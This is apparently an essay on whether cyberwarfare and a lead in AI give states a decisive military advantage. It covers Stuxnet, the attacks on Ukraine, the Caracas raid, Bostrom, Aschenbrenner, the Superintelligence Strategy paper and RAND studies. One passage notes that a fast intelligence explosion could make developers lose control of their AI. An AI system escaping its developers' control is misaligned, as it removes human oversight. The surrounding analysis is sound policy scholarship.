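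In *Douhet, Brodie, & Cyberspace*, James Torrence turned to air power instead. Douhet had argued that a defender needs far more aircraft than an attacker because the attacker chooses the target. Torrence saw the same imbalance in cyberspace and suggested defeating some attacks at their point of origin, but he also followed Brodie's advice to protect one's own means of retaliation.

Douhet's "nests and eggs" were airfields and factories, but a team of hackers can buy new laptops, rent servers in another country and restore its tools from a backup. Attacking is also not always cheaper than defending. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, estimated in 2017 that the Stuxnet attack on Iran, the best-known act of cyber sabotage, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

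### Why the damage needs a follow-up

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that controlling important networks for a few days would rarely achieve much by itself. Engineers would restart systems, restore data and run equipment by hand, and the balance of power would return to what it was. The attacker would have to exploit the disruption while it lasted, normally by using force.

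Gartzke applied this to the common fear of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Japan attacked the American fleet in 1941 to gain time for conquering Southeast Asia. An attack on American networks with no conquest to follow would anger the United States without weakening it for long.

An attack that blinds an air-defense network for six hours is almost useless unless the attacker has aircraft close enough to strike in that time. Gartzke therefore expected cyberwar to help states that were already strong.

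Some damage lasts longer than this argument suggests. A utility may wait a year or more to replace a large transformer, and nobody can take back a stolen secret. But publicly known cases of hackers destroying heavy equipment are rare.

### Threatening with a secret weapon

The threat of a blackout might coerce an enemy without the use of force, but only if the enemy believes it. In Schelling's example, the Mexican government had seen the bombardment of Vera Cruz and could do little to prevent another. After Hiroshima, Japan knew what the new weapon did, but that knowledge did not help it stop a second bomb.

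A cyber threat loses its force when the target learns enough about it to know what to fix. If a state announces that it can stop a rival's trains, the rival may think it is bluffing, but if the state proves it by stopping one line, the rival's engineers will start looking for the intruder in the signaling system.

A state can get around this if it has several independent ways in. If it has access to five power companies through one shared flaw, demonstrating its access to one may lose it access to all five. If it uses a different flaw for each company, it may keep its access to the other four, although all of them will now be searching their networks.

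Ransomware gangs solve this problem differently, by scrambling the victim's data first and then selling the key. The victim doesn't have to take the gang's word that it can do damage, and learning how the gang got in does not unscramble the data. This works for extorting money because many companies would rather pay than lose their files, but a government is unlikely to give up a province to get its files back. A 2026 Lawfare article suggested that American cyber pressure on Venezuela might succeed if Washington tied it to limited, precise demands, while acknowledging that such coercion is notoriously difficult.

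Secrecy also makes governments reluctant to use their cyber tools. In 2011 American officials considered hacking Libya's air defenses before bombing the country, but decided against it. One official later said they had run out of time to prepare, while another compared their best cyber tools to a Ferrari that stays in the garage until the big race.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies subversion, offered a more general explanation for disappointing results in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers work secretly inside systems that other people designed and can change. Maschmeyer argued that they want three things that conflict:

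- Speed is how quickly they can prepare and carry out an operation.
- Intensity is how much harm it does.
- Control is how well they can direct the effects and avoid early discovery.

Attackers who work faster have less time to study the target, so their attacks tend to do less harm or have unintended effects. More harmful attacks usually take longer to prepare and carry a higher risk of discovery.

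Maschmeyer tested this on the five major disruptive cyber operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2018, using interviews, leaked documents and forensic reports. In December 2015, after months of preparation, Russian hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A more automated attack in 2016 blacked out part of Kyiv for little more than an hour.

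In 2017 Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread by itself and caused about $10 billion in damage, by an American government estimate. But much of the damage was outside Ukraine, and some of the victims were Russian companies.

The trilemma is only a tendency. It describes what a team of a given size and skill can do, and a larger or more skilled team might gain speed while giving up less intensity or control. Five operations by one country are also a small sample, but they fit the pattern well, and none forced Ukraine to change its policy.

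### Gains without war or coercion

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that this debate has the wrong subject, because states mostly use cyberspace to take things, without threatening anyone or starting a war. No single theft is worth a military response, but the gains build up. China stole design data for the American F-35 fighter, which may have saved it years of research. North Korea steals cryptocurrency, which helps pay for its missiles and nuclear weapons.

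On this view, nobody can hold cyberspace, because systems change constantly. A state does well by keeping the initiative, which means finding and closing flaws before its rivals use them. Cyber Command adopted much the same approach in 2018, called "persistent engagement". As part of it, the command sends teams to look for intruders on the networks of friendly countries. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026), a report to Congress from the head of Cyber Command, reports more than a hundred such deployments to over 30 countries in recent years.

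The theory explains why states keep hacking each other even though they win few concessions, but it is hard to test because almost any successful intrusion counts as a gain and nobody knows how the gains add up. A state that steals blueprints for a fighter jet still has to build the engine and train the pilots. Persistent hacking may change which side is stronger when a war begins, but that side would still have to win it.

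### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel designed Stuxnet to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on USB drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings.

In 2010, David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded from inspectors' reports that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. In a 2011 follow-up, they judged that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, because the remaining centrifuges made up for the lost ones.

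The attackers also wanted the Iranians to distrust their own equipment and staff. A participant told the journalist David Sanger that when a few centrifuges failed, operators shut down whole groups of 164 machines to look for sabotage. Managers also fired people. This effect ended, or at least changed, in 2010, when security researchers found the malware on computers outside the plant and published what it did.

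Stuxnet did physical damage without killing anyone or starting a war, whereas an air raid might have done either. It did not end Iran's enrichment program. In June 2025 the United States attacked Natanz and two other Iranian nuclear sites with bombers and cruise missiles.

### Counting cyberattacks

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 violent events in the war in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. They used a statistical model to test whether recent changes in one series helped predict changes in the other. If cyberattacks shaped the fighting, a burst of them should tend to come before a change in the violence.

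They found little or no such effect. Hackers on both sides also had trouble responding to events on the battlefield. Data from the Syrian civil war gave a similar result.

Many of these attacks were crude, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working. A single secret operation against a radar would hardly show up among them, even if it mattered more than all the others. The study is therefore good evidence about typical wartime cyberattacks but weaker evidence about the most effective ones.

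In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that 11 of them, or about 6 percent, led the target to concede something. The successful attackers generally used other kinds of pressure as well, so even this figure may overstate the effect of the cyber operations themselves.

Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion from the air succeeded in 36 percent of attempts, but the two figures are not directly comparable. They counted only attempts at coercion, whereas many of the 192 cyber operations were espionage, and spies who want to stay hidden don't make demands. The cyber data would also omit threats that succeeded in private. Even so, if cyberattacks were a strong means of coercion, 15 years of rivalry should have produced more than a handful of clear cases.

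### Ukraine in 2022 and after

Both datasets end before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian hackers broke into the management network of a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that erased essential data on tens of thousands of customers' modems. The customers included the Ukrainian army and a German wind-power company, which lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines.

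The Viasat attack met Gartzke's condition better than almost any earlier cyberattack, because the Russian army was ready to exploit the confusion. But Ukrainian forces switched to other means of communication, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the satellite link had mainly been a backup for landlines.

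In *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024), Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, tried to work out what hackers had contributed to this war and others. He thought earlier writers had confused very different kinds of operations, so he divided them by time and place (before a war, behind the lines, or in battle) and by five purposes, including stealing information, disrupting networks, undermining trust and disabling equipment. He found at least possible examples for 13 of the 15 combinations, most of them from Ukraine.

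| | Stealing information | Disabling infrastructure or weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Russian spying on Ukraine's military and foreign partners | Power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 |
| Behind the lines | Russian spying on Ukraine's railways | The Viasat attack |
| In battle | Possible Russian tracking of howitzers through gunners' phones | Drone hacking by both sides |

Many of these operations seem to have helped locally. But Healey also quotes *The Economist*'s judgment that they had no systemic effects and were arguably less cost-effective than shells and missiles.

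Cyberattacks helped Russia when it invaded Georgia in 2008, but the invasion would probably have succeeded without them. During the invasion, 35 percent of Georgia's internet networks worked less well than usual, and the national bank suspended electronic services for 11 days. The attacks made it harder for the government to respond and to tell its side of the story, but Russian troops and aircraft won the war within five days.

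Healey is more hopeful about some future uses of cyberattacks. He cites a 2022 study by J. D. Work that modeled battles between American and Chinese fleets. Such fleets exchange large salvos of missiles, so a small early advantage can decide which side has ships left to fire back. In the model, cyberattacks in support of the missiles made a substantial difference. Such a model can estimate how much cyberattacks would help if they worked, but not how likely they are to work. Healey thinks the uncertainty is extremely high, and that two seemingly identical operations may have opposite results.

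He also points out that a flaw in common software might disable every ship that runs the software at the same moment, whereas a bomb hits only one ship. NotPetya spread so widely because so many organizations used the same unpatched version of Windows. If an attacker found a flaw like that in an enemy's weapons, Gartzke's argument about temporary harm would matter much less, because a fleet that stops working for one day during a battle may be sunk before it recovers.

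### The Caracas raid

The United States tried cyber operations against the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, before it sent troops. *The Cyber Regime Change Pipe Dream* (Uren, 2025) recounts two from Donald Trump's first term. The CIA disabled the computer network of Maduro's intelligence service, and Cyber Command interrupted the satellite communications of Russian mercenaries who had come to protect him. Both operations worked as planned, but Maduro stayed in power.

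On January 3, 2026, American helicopters flew into Caracas, and special forces seized Maduro and his wife. Parts of the city lost power during the raid, which Trump told reporters was "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the top American officer, said the operation involved more than 150 aircraft, and that Cyber Command, Space Command and others had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the helicopters. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s new ‘non-kinetic effects cell’ bolsters Gen. Caine’s goal* reports both men's remarks.

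Unnamed officials went further in a *New York Times* report, *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026). They said that a cyberattack had cut the power in a way that allowed it to come back on, and that cyberweapons had interfered with air-defense radar. *Fortune*'s *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) stated that the blackout did not come from bombed towers or cut power lines.

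But someone had attacked the grid physically. Venezuela's state power company reported severe damage to two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and listed dozens of neighborhoods that still had no electricity the next day. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates harm to civilians, published the exact locations of both substations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos of large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil, and reports damage to a third substation, at the Fuerte Tiuna military base. Power-grid and military experts who saw the videos thought this damage could have caused the blackouts without any hacking.

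Only areas near the operation went dark, which an infrastructure expert cited in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) found significant, but either a cyberattack or wrecked substations could have caused that pattern. The length of the outages is more informative, because operators can often reverse a cyberattack within minutes but need longer to work around broken equipment. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that very few areas got their power back within minutes, while others were without it for a couple of hours. This favors physical damage as the main cause, but hackers could still have switched the power off shortly before the shooting started.

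Control-room records might show whether breakers opened before the first shots, but neither government has published any. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. American officials benefit from a reputation for precise cyberattacks, and the Venezuelan power company would rather blame missiles than admit that it left its systems open to hackers. The grid was also in such bad condition that it often failed without being attacked. In 2019 Maduro blamed an American cyberattack for a huge blackout that most experts attributed to a fire and years of neglect, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. In September 2026 Otto still described the cause of the January outages as uncertain.

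The same difficulty applies to the air defenses. Hackers may have interfered with some radars, but Navy jamming aircraft took part in the raid, and Caine said American aircraft also used weapons against the defenses. Venezuela's most powerful radar was already out of order. RUSI, a British defense institute, concluded that even if hackers caused the blackout, the raid succeeded mainly for other reasons.

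Cyber spying may have contributed more to Maduro's capture than the blackout did. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September that cyber operations had built the "flawless intelligence picture" that located Maduro (Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). He also said that American troops reached Maduro within four minutes of landing. Ellis was praising his own agency and gave no details that outsiders could check, but his claim about cyber operations is plausible and fits the wartime record of codebreaking.

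The raid removed Maduro but left his government in place under his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez. Three days later, as RUSI notes, Trump announced that the United States would receive as much as 50 million barrels of Venezuelan oil. The Venezuelan state oil company said it was still negotiating.

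## The claim that a lead in AI would be decisive, 2014 to 2026

Advocates of sea power, air power, information and cyberwar each focused on one domain. Those who argue that a lead in AI would be decisive expect a capable enough system to design better aircraft, sensors, drones and malware at the same time, so that an enemy who lost one domain could no longer fall back on another.

### Bostrom and Aschenbrenner

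Bostrom defined decisive strategic advantage in 2014, but he did not think that every lead in AI would give one. He thought this depended mainly on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this "takeoff" lasted days or weeks, the first project would probably complete it before any rival had begun its own. If it lasted decades, rivals could copy, buy or steal what they needed, and several projects would advance together. A takeoff of months or a few years might or might not give the leader a decisive advantage. Bostrom noted that in earlier races for strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, the runner-up had usually caught up within a few years.

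Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research, perhaps by 2027. Millions of copies working day and night might then make a decade's progress in a year or less. Amadori and colleagues quote his view that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because in those months AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thought the advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed rival.

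Aschenbrenner's main military example was the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the coalition had been a couple of decades ahead of Iraq in technology, and that a state one to three years ahead in superintelligence might have a similar margin over everyone else. The example gives his argument limited support, because Iraq had a badly trained army and no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power after the war. The coalition's lead helped it win a campaign quickly, but dictating terms to China or Russia would be much harder.

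### One source of many weapons

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest version of the argument. (Dan Hendrycks runs an AI safety organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) The paper describes superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, as a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". The advantage from a single new weapon lasts until the enemy learns to counter it, but superintelligence could renew the advantage each time by producing another weapon.

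In earlier wars the enemy usually found an answer. Britain adopted convoys in 1917, Taliban fighters camouflaged their vehicles, and Ukrainian engineers closed their circuit breakers by hand. But people had to devise and carry out each answer, which took from hours to months. Suppose a state's AI disables an enemy's air-defense network. The enemy switches to separate mobile radars, and the AI finds them in satellite data. The enemy jams the drones sent to attack them, and the AI produces drones that need no radio link. If this goes on in several domains at once, the enemy's engineers may never catch up.

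The enemy could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of advantage.

| | Subnuclear dominance | Strategic monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader could do | Project power widely and subdue its opponents | Impose its will on every rival |
| Rivals' nuclear deterrent | Still works | No longer works |
| Possible means | A cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, electromagnetic-pulse devices, advanced drones | Ways to find missile submarines and mobile launchers, a missile defense that stops retaliation |

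Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues write that it would turn international politics from anarchy, in which no state has authority over the others, into hierarchy. Subnuclear dominance could end a war against a state without nuclear weapons. But using it against a nuclear power might be dangerous, because a government whose power grid and water supply had just failed would still have its missiles and might think it had little to lose.

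These weapons are mostly conjectures, and listing them doesn't show that any would work. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the only nation with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But Hernán Cortés did not win with Spanish weapons alone. He besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed many of the defenders. He also built thirteen small warships to control the lake around the city, but the city still held out for more than two months.

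RAND researchers were more guarded. In March 2025, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators to imagine a company announcing an AI model as capable as a million programmers, each in the top 1 percent. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his warning that such AI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon".

Mitre was drawing on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd, which listed wonder weapons as the first of the five problems. Their example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate with its own cyberattacks. Such an attack would give the attacker subnuclear dominance at most. They also observed that scientific breakthroughs seldom produce an immediately decisive weapon, and that how well an institution adopts a technology usually matters more than who gets it first.

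### Conditions for a decisive military advantage

What would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage? Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer with conditions that come to three:

1. Military power has to rise in a sudden leap. If it rises gradually, other states can build their own systems and keep roughly level.
2. The leap has to come before rivals can interfere. If they see early on where a project is heading, they can use threats or force to stop it.
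3. The new AI has to overcome existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence would meet these conditions. They aim to show that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should also expect a race for it to be extremely dangerous, because a rival about to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack first.

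Their analysis also shows that meeting all three conditions together would be hard. A project of this size needs large data centers and chip factories, which are hard to hide. A rival that notices them might not attack if it thinks it can win the race itself, but it will think so only if the race is close. The leader may therefore have to choose between a wide lead that provokes an attack and a narrow one that gives it little advantage.

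A state that fails to meet the third condition could still win a war against an enemy without nuclear weapons. Most wars are fought against such enemies, including all the wars in which air power came closest to winning by itself.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any state's lead would be wide enough to be decisive. They describe AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who favor a race seem to assume that whoever reaches a certain level will have power over everyone below it, including a rival one level down. But the leader may need to be far ahead, for example at level 30 when its rival is at level 15. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) also says that AI systems only slightly less capable than the leading one might be able to resist it.

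Distillation also gives followers a cheap way to catch up. A company asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that an adversary can do this without breaking into any military computer, because the Pentagon's systems rely on models that their makers have released to the public.

Another way is to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most capable state hackers. AI could help the companies close this gap, but it would also help the thieves.

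Recent estimates put the American lead over China at a few months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the two countries' best models was once 12 to 14 months and had narrowed to two or three by 2026. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that open-source Chinese models trail the most advanced closed American ones by roughly three to six months, a gap that the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged when it released its V4 model. Broader estimates from the research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months.

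All these figures compare only released models. The leading American labs have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies also have private ones. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the true gap may therefore be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

The lead could also grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that future AI may find more efficient ways to train its successors, which could speed up the leader's progress.

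Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the follower keeps to the old pace, then after a year the leader has made two years' worth of progress at that pace and the follower one year's worth, so the gap has grown from three months' worth to fifteen. If the follower speeds up too, and reaches every level three months after the leader, the delay stays the same, but the gap in capability grows to six months' worth at the old pace because both are now moving twice as fast.

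People who expect an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one, think the lead would grow much faster than this. That is their best reply to the objection that leads are small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the same speed would make developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and a government cannot win a war with a system it no longer controls.

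### From a better model to a stronger military

Armed forces also need time to turn a better model into better weapons and tactics. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity changed armed forces in many ways, but slowly, and that the benefits depended heavily on civilian industry and skilled workers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite this finding as a reason to doubt that any state could quickly turn AI into military dominance. In their view, military strength depends largely on having enough of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how much AI can speed up production.

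The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to seven months effectively meaningless because militaries take years to absorb new technology. For example, one air force might have a new model today but need three years to fit it into its targeting system. A rival that gets an equally good model six months later but needs only two years to fit it would have it in service six months sooner.

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that private companies and universities make most AI-assisted discoveries in the United States, using commercial models, and that these discoveries soon spread to rivals. It proposes that the government build a "conversion machine" to spot useful breakthroughs and turn them into working defenses before others do.

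Aschenbrenner's side can reply that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, might speed up its own adoption. It might write the software, run the tests, train the staff and redesign the factories, so that a change that used to take decades took a few years. This is plausible for software, since a military can copy a cyberweapon in seconds, but a drone needs motors, batteries, explosives and somebody to build it. An AI leader could therefore put cyberweapons into service fastest, but victims of cyberattacks have so far mostly been able to repair the damage within hours or days.

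### Sabotage by rivals

A state falling behind in AI may try to slow the leader down. It could secretly spoil the training of a new model, attack a data center's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such sabotage already restrains the major powers, and they call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

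*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, each side chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. This version leaves out the ability of real governments to watch each other, retaliate and bargain over many years. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game whose players decide when to attack a competitor's AI industry. Its designers want to learn how beliefs about the speed of progress affect the willingness to take risks.

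The leader can defend against sabotage by using AI to find flaws in its own networks and by guarding its data centers more closely. It may also learn to spread training over many sites, so that bombing one achieves little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could delay progress but not stop it for good, because they expect algorithms and chips to keep improving whatever happens to the largest data centers. A missile attack on a data center might also start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid.

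Still, a saboteur only has to delay the leader by the length of the lead. A three-month delay would cancel a three-month lead, but a lead of several years would be much harder to cancel this way. This is one more reason so much of the argument depends on the size of the lead.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Those four years are the best available test of what a country can gain from being the only one with an overwhelming weapon.

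The United States could not use its monopoly on atomic bombs to dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe and supported a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. It also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, under which the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. In June 1948 Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. American and British planes supplied the western sectors with food and coal, and Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months.

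The United States controlled the most destructive weapon yet built, the atomic bomb, but it had few at first, about 9 in 1946 and 13 in 1947. By 1949 it had well over a hundred. That spring a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

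The American nuclear monopoly probably had some value. It made Americans more willing to shrink their armed forces from about 12 million people to fewer than 2 million, and it may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, although nobody has shown that Stalin wanted to attack. The historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that American nuclear weapons made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because Stalin did not want to look weak.

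The monopoly also ended much sooner than the Americans had expected. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets might need twenty years, and in 1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. People have similar worries today about stolen model weights, but a thief would need only computers to run them, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors and a plutonium industry before it could use the bomb design.

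The United States never seriously tried to use its nuclear monopoly to impose its terms on Moscow, so the monopoly years can't show the most it could have achieved. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually close to a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought that a determined American government might have built a large arsenal and used it, or threatened to, against any Soviet nuclear program. A state with a monopoly on superintelligence might be more ruthless than Truman's government and have many new weapons instead of one. But it would face the same choice between killing huge numbers of people and accepting less than complete domination.

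### Four competitions

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and six other RAND researchers looked separately at quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense. Most of the debate about superintelligence instead treats military power as one quantity that rises with AI.

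On quantity, they concluded that AI could favor large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example with 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each nine times as deadly as an enemy drone, against 950 of the drones. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

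- Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, and about 304 of them survive, because 304² is roughly the difference between the two totals. In this model, a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so three times as many aircraft can match a ninefold advantage in quality.

RAND estimated that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would. If a J-20 were nine times as deadly, the side with the robots could match a J-20 force with three times as many aircraft, at about 64 percent of the cost (3 ÷ 4.7).

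The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If the drones arrived a few at a time, the fight would be closer to Lanchester's linear law, which multiplies quality by the plain number of units. The fighters would then win by 2,700 to 950. The side with more aircraft therefore needs to bring them together, which takes communications, bases and fuel. Even so, the example counts against the idea that the best AI wins, because a state with slightly worse software and many more factories might win.

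The researchers expect AI to improve both hiding and finding. Better software can combine data from many sensors, but it can also direct decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. They point out that combining sensor data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can always do it quickly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because computers often find good enough answers to such problems. Their better argument is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyze data it does not have, and a careful enemy can limit or corrupt what the sensors collect.

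The RAND team expects command to change less. Many armies now use "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local commanders decide how to reach them. The team thinks this will remain the best arrangement, because a unit at the front and its headquarters will still know different things, however good the software is at each end.

In cyberspace, the researchers expect AI to help defenders in the long run, mainly by finding flaws in software before anyone installs it. Attackers will always get into some networks, and the defenders' own AI will be a new target.

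The team warns the United States against planning on an unassailable lead and recommends preparing for enemies who adapt, according to Homeland Security News Wire, which published the study's main findings. The study is preliminary and does not prove that a large enough lead would fail. But in three of the four competitions it examines, AI also helps the side the leader would be trying to beat, by giving it cheap drones, better decoys or safer software.

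### From AI superiority to victory

Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the path to victory into stages, any of which can fail. A country must first develop better AI and then deploy it. The AI must then provide a specific competitive advantage, and the country needs a theory of victory for turning that advantage into something worth having.

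Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, using examples from chess, athletics, finance, cybersecurity and game theory. For each type, he asks when better AI would be decisive, substantial, negligible or counterproductive. The same advantage can move between these categories. For instance, British decrypts of messages about Rommel's supply ships lost most of their value while Malta was out of action.

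Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but thinks other shortages and enemy countermeasures will limit how many. He adds that the lead in AI may be "too small and fleeting" to provide many decisive advantages.

Lohn then lists six kinds of theory of victory, among them cooperation, dominance and denial. Cooperation means seeking gains that rivals can share. Dominance means that a stronger side enforces its will on a weaker one that can do little to resist, and he considers it the main American approach to AI. Denial means keeping opponents from reaching their goals, as the United States tries to do when it restricts exports of advanced chips.

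How much AI a country needs depends heavily on its theory of victory. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory* (2024), a summary of a talk on a possible war with China, reports a separate list by RAND researchers: dominance, denial, devaluing, brinkmanship and cost-imposition. They argued that limiting a country's war aims reduces the risk of escalation. If the United States used an AI lead to help Taiwan sink an invasion fleet, it would need an advantage around one island for perhaps a few weeks. Leaving China unable to fight at all would require the United States to win in every domain and deal with China's nuclear weapons too.

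### Why multiplying the links can mislead

Lohn's chain can be split into five steps: build the better AI, put it into service, gain a real advantage from it, keep that advantage while the enemy responds, and turn it into victory. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

The result changes if the size of the AI lead affects every step. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the lead turns out to be large, in which case each step succeeds 96 percent of the time. If the lead turns out to be small, each step succeeds only 32 percent of the time. Averaged over both cases, each step still has an 80 percent chance:

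0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.80

The chance that all five succeed is now much higher:

0.75 × 0.96⁵ + 0.25 × 0.32⁵ ≈ 0.61

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how believers and skeptics can agree about every step and still disagree about the result. Believers think that a lead big enough to break into an enemy's networks would also be big enough to find its launchers and outpace its engineers. Skeptics think that the steps fail for separate reasons, such as a shortage of missiles, a slow procurement office or a population that refuses to cooperate, and that better AI would fix only some of these.

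Success at one step can also make failure at another more likely. In the worst case, no two of the five possible failures ever happen together. Each failure then accounts for a different fifth of the possible outcomes, so one step always fails. Depending on how the steps are connected, the chance that all five succeed can be anything from zero to 80 percent.

If the leader in AI gets better at finding a rival's missile submarines, the rival has a reason to fire the missiles before losing them. A rival that sees a small lead becoming a large one also has more reason to attack the leader's data centers while it still can.

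## AI agents and control of cyberspace

Until recently, skilled people did nearly all the work of a cyberattack, and governments never had enough of them. Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, thinks this shortage did most to keep cyberattacks from having strategic effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a RAND paper, he gives three reasons why governments have almost always used cyber weapons for tactical purposes, even while calling them strategic:

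- Attackers struggled to predict what their operations would do.
- Complex secrecy rules got in the way. (A general can't plan a campaign around a tool that only a few officials may know about.)
- Attackers could not assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

Sulmeyer expects AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, to help most with the shortage of experts. A team that could once prepare attacks on five power companies might prepare attacks on fifty if agents did most of the work. A better model cannot change the secrecy rules, but it might predict effects better by rehearsing an attack on a copy of the enemy's network, if the attacker knows enough about that network to copy it.

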